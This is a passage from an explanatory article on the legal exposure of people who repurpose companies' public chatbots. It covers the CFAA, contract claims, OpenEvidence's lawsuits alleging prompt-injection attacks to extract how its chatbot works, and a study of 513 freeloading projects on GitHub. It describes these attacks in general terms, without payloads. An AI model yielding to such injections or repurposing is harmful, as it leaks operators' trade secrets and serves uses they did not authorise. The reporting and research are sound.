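Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, thought that connecting Chipotle's chatbot to a coding tool went beyond the modifications the company's terms allow. But Lev-Aritz saw the main risk in the project's invitation to others, since its page explained how to do the same with the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. Lev-Aritz thought the invitation established intent, which could support a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and gave more companies a reason to sue.

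The two opinions mostly concern different acts, so both could be right. But intent is only one part of a CFAA claim. If everyone is authorised to use a public chatbot, inviting more people to use it does not make their access unauthorised. The invitation might better support a contract claim, or it might just attract the attention of a company willing to sue.

Lev-Aritz added that damages are hard to quantify when a service is public and the misuse barely affects the company's costs. At the illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a 2,000-token program costs one cent, so computing costs would reach $5,000 only after 500,000 such programs. Fixing a chatbot would usually be cheaper for a company than suing, and Chipotle had not sued by June 4. Someone who sells access is a more promising target for a lawsuit, because sales records could show how much they sold and earned.

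### Lawsuits and other enforcement

OpenEvidence has brought some of the most closely related cases to date. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, alleging that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt-injection attacks to make OpenEvidence's chatbot reveal how it worked. The *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) also included claims under the CFAA, copyright law and contract law. In June OpenEvidence filed similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health.

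Doximity then bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the first suit in October but planned to pursue its allegations in the Doximity case. About a week later it settled with Veracity, which left only the Doximity suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Neither finished case produced a judgment on whether a prompt can be unauthorised access. A judgment might have had little bearing on ordinary off-topic use, because OpenEvidence accused its competitors of taking trade secrets, not of getting free answers to unrelated questions.

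Hou and colleagues found that GitHub had put warnings about malicious content on two of the 513 freeloading projects and required visitors to sign in to see those pages. These restrictions appear to fall under GitHub's policy on malware and exploits, so they are not evidence that GitHub removes projects for breaking AI providers' terms. The researchers reported all 513 projects to GitHub and notified the providers of the 64 services.
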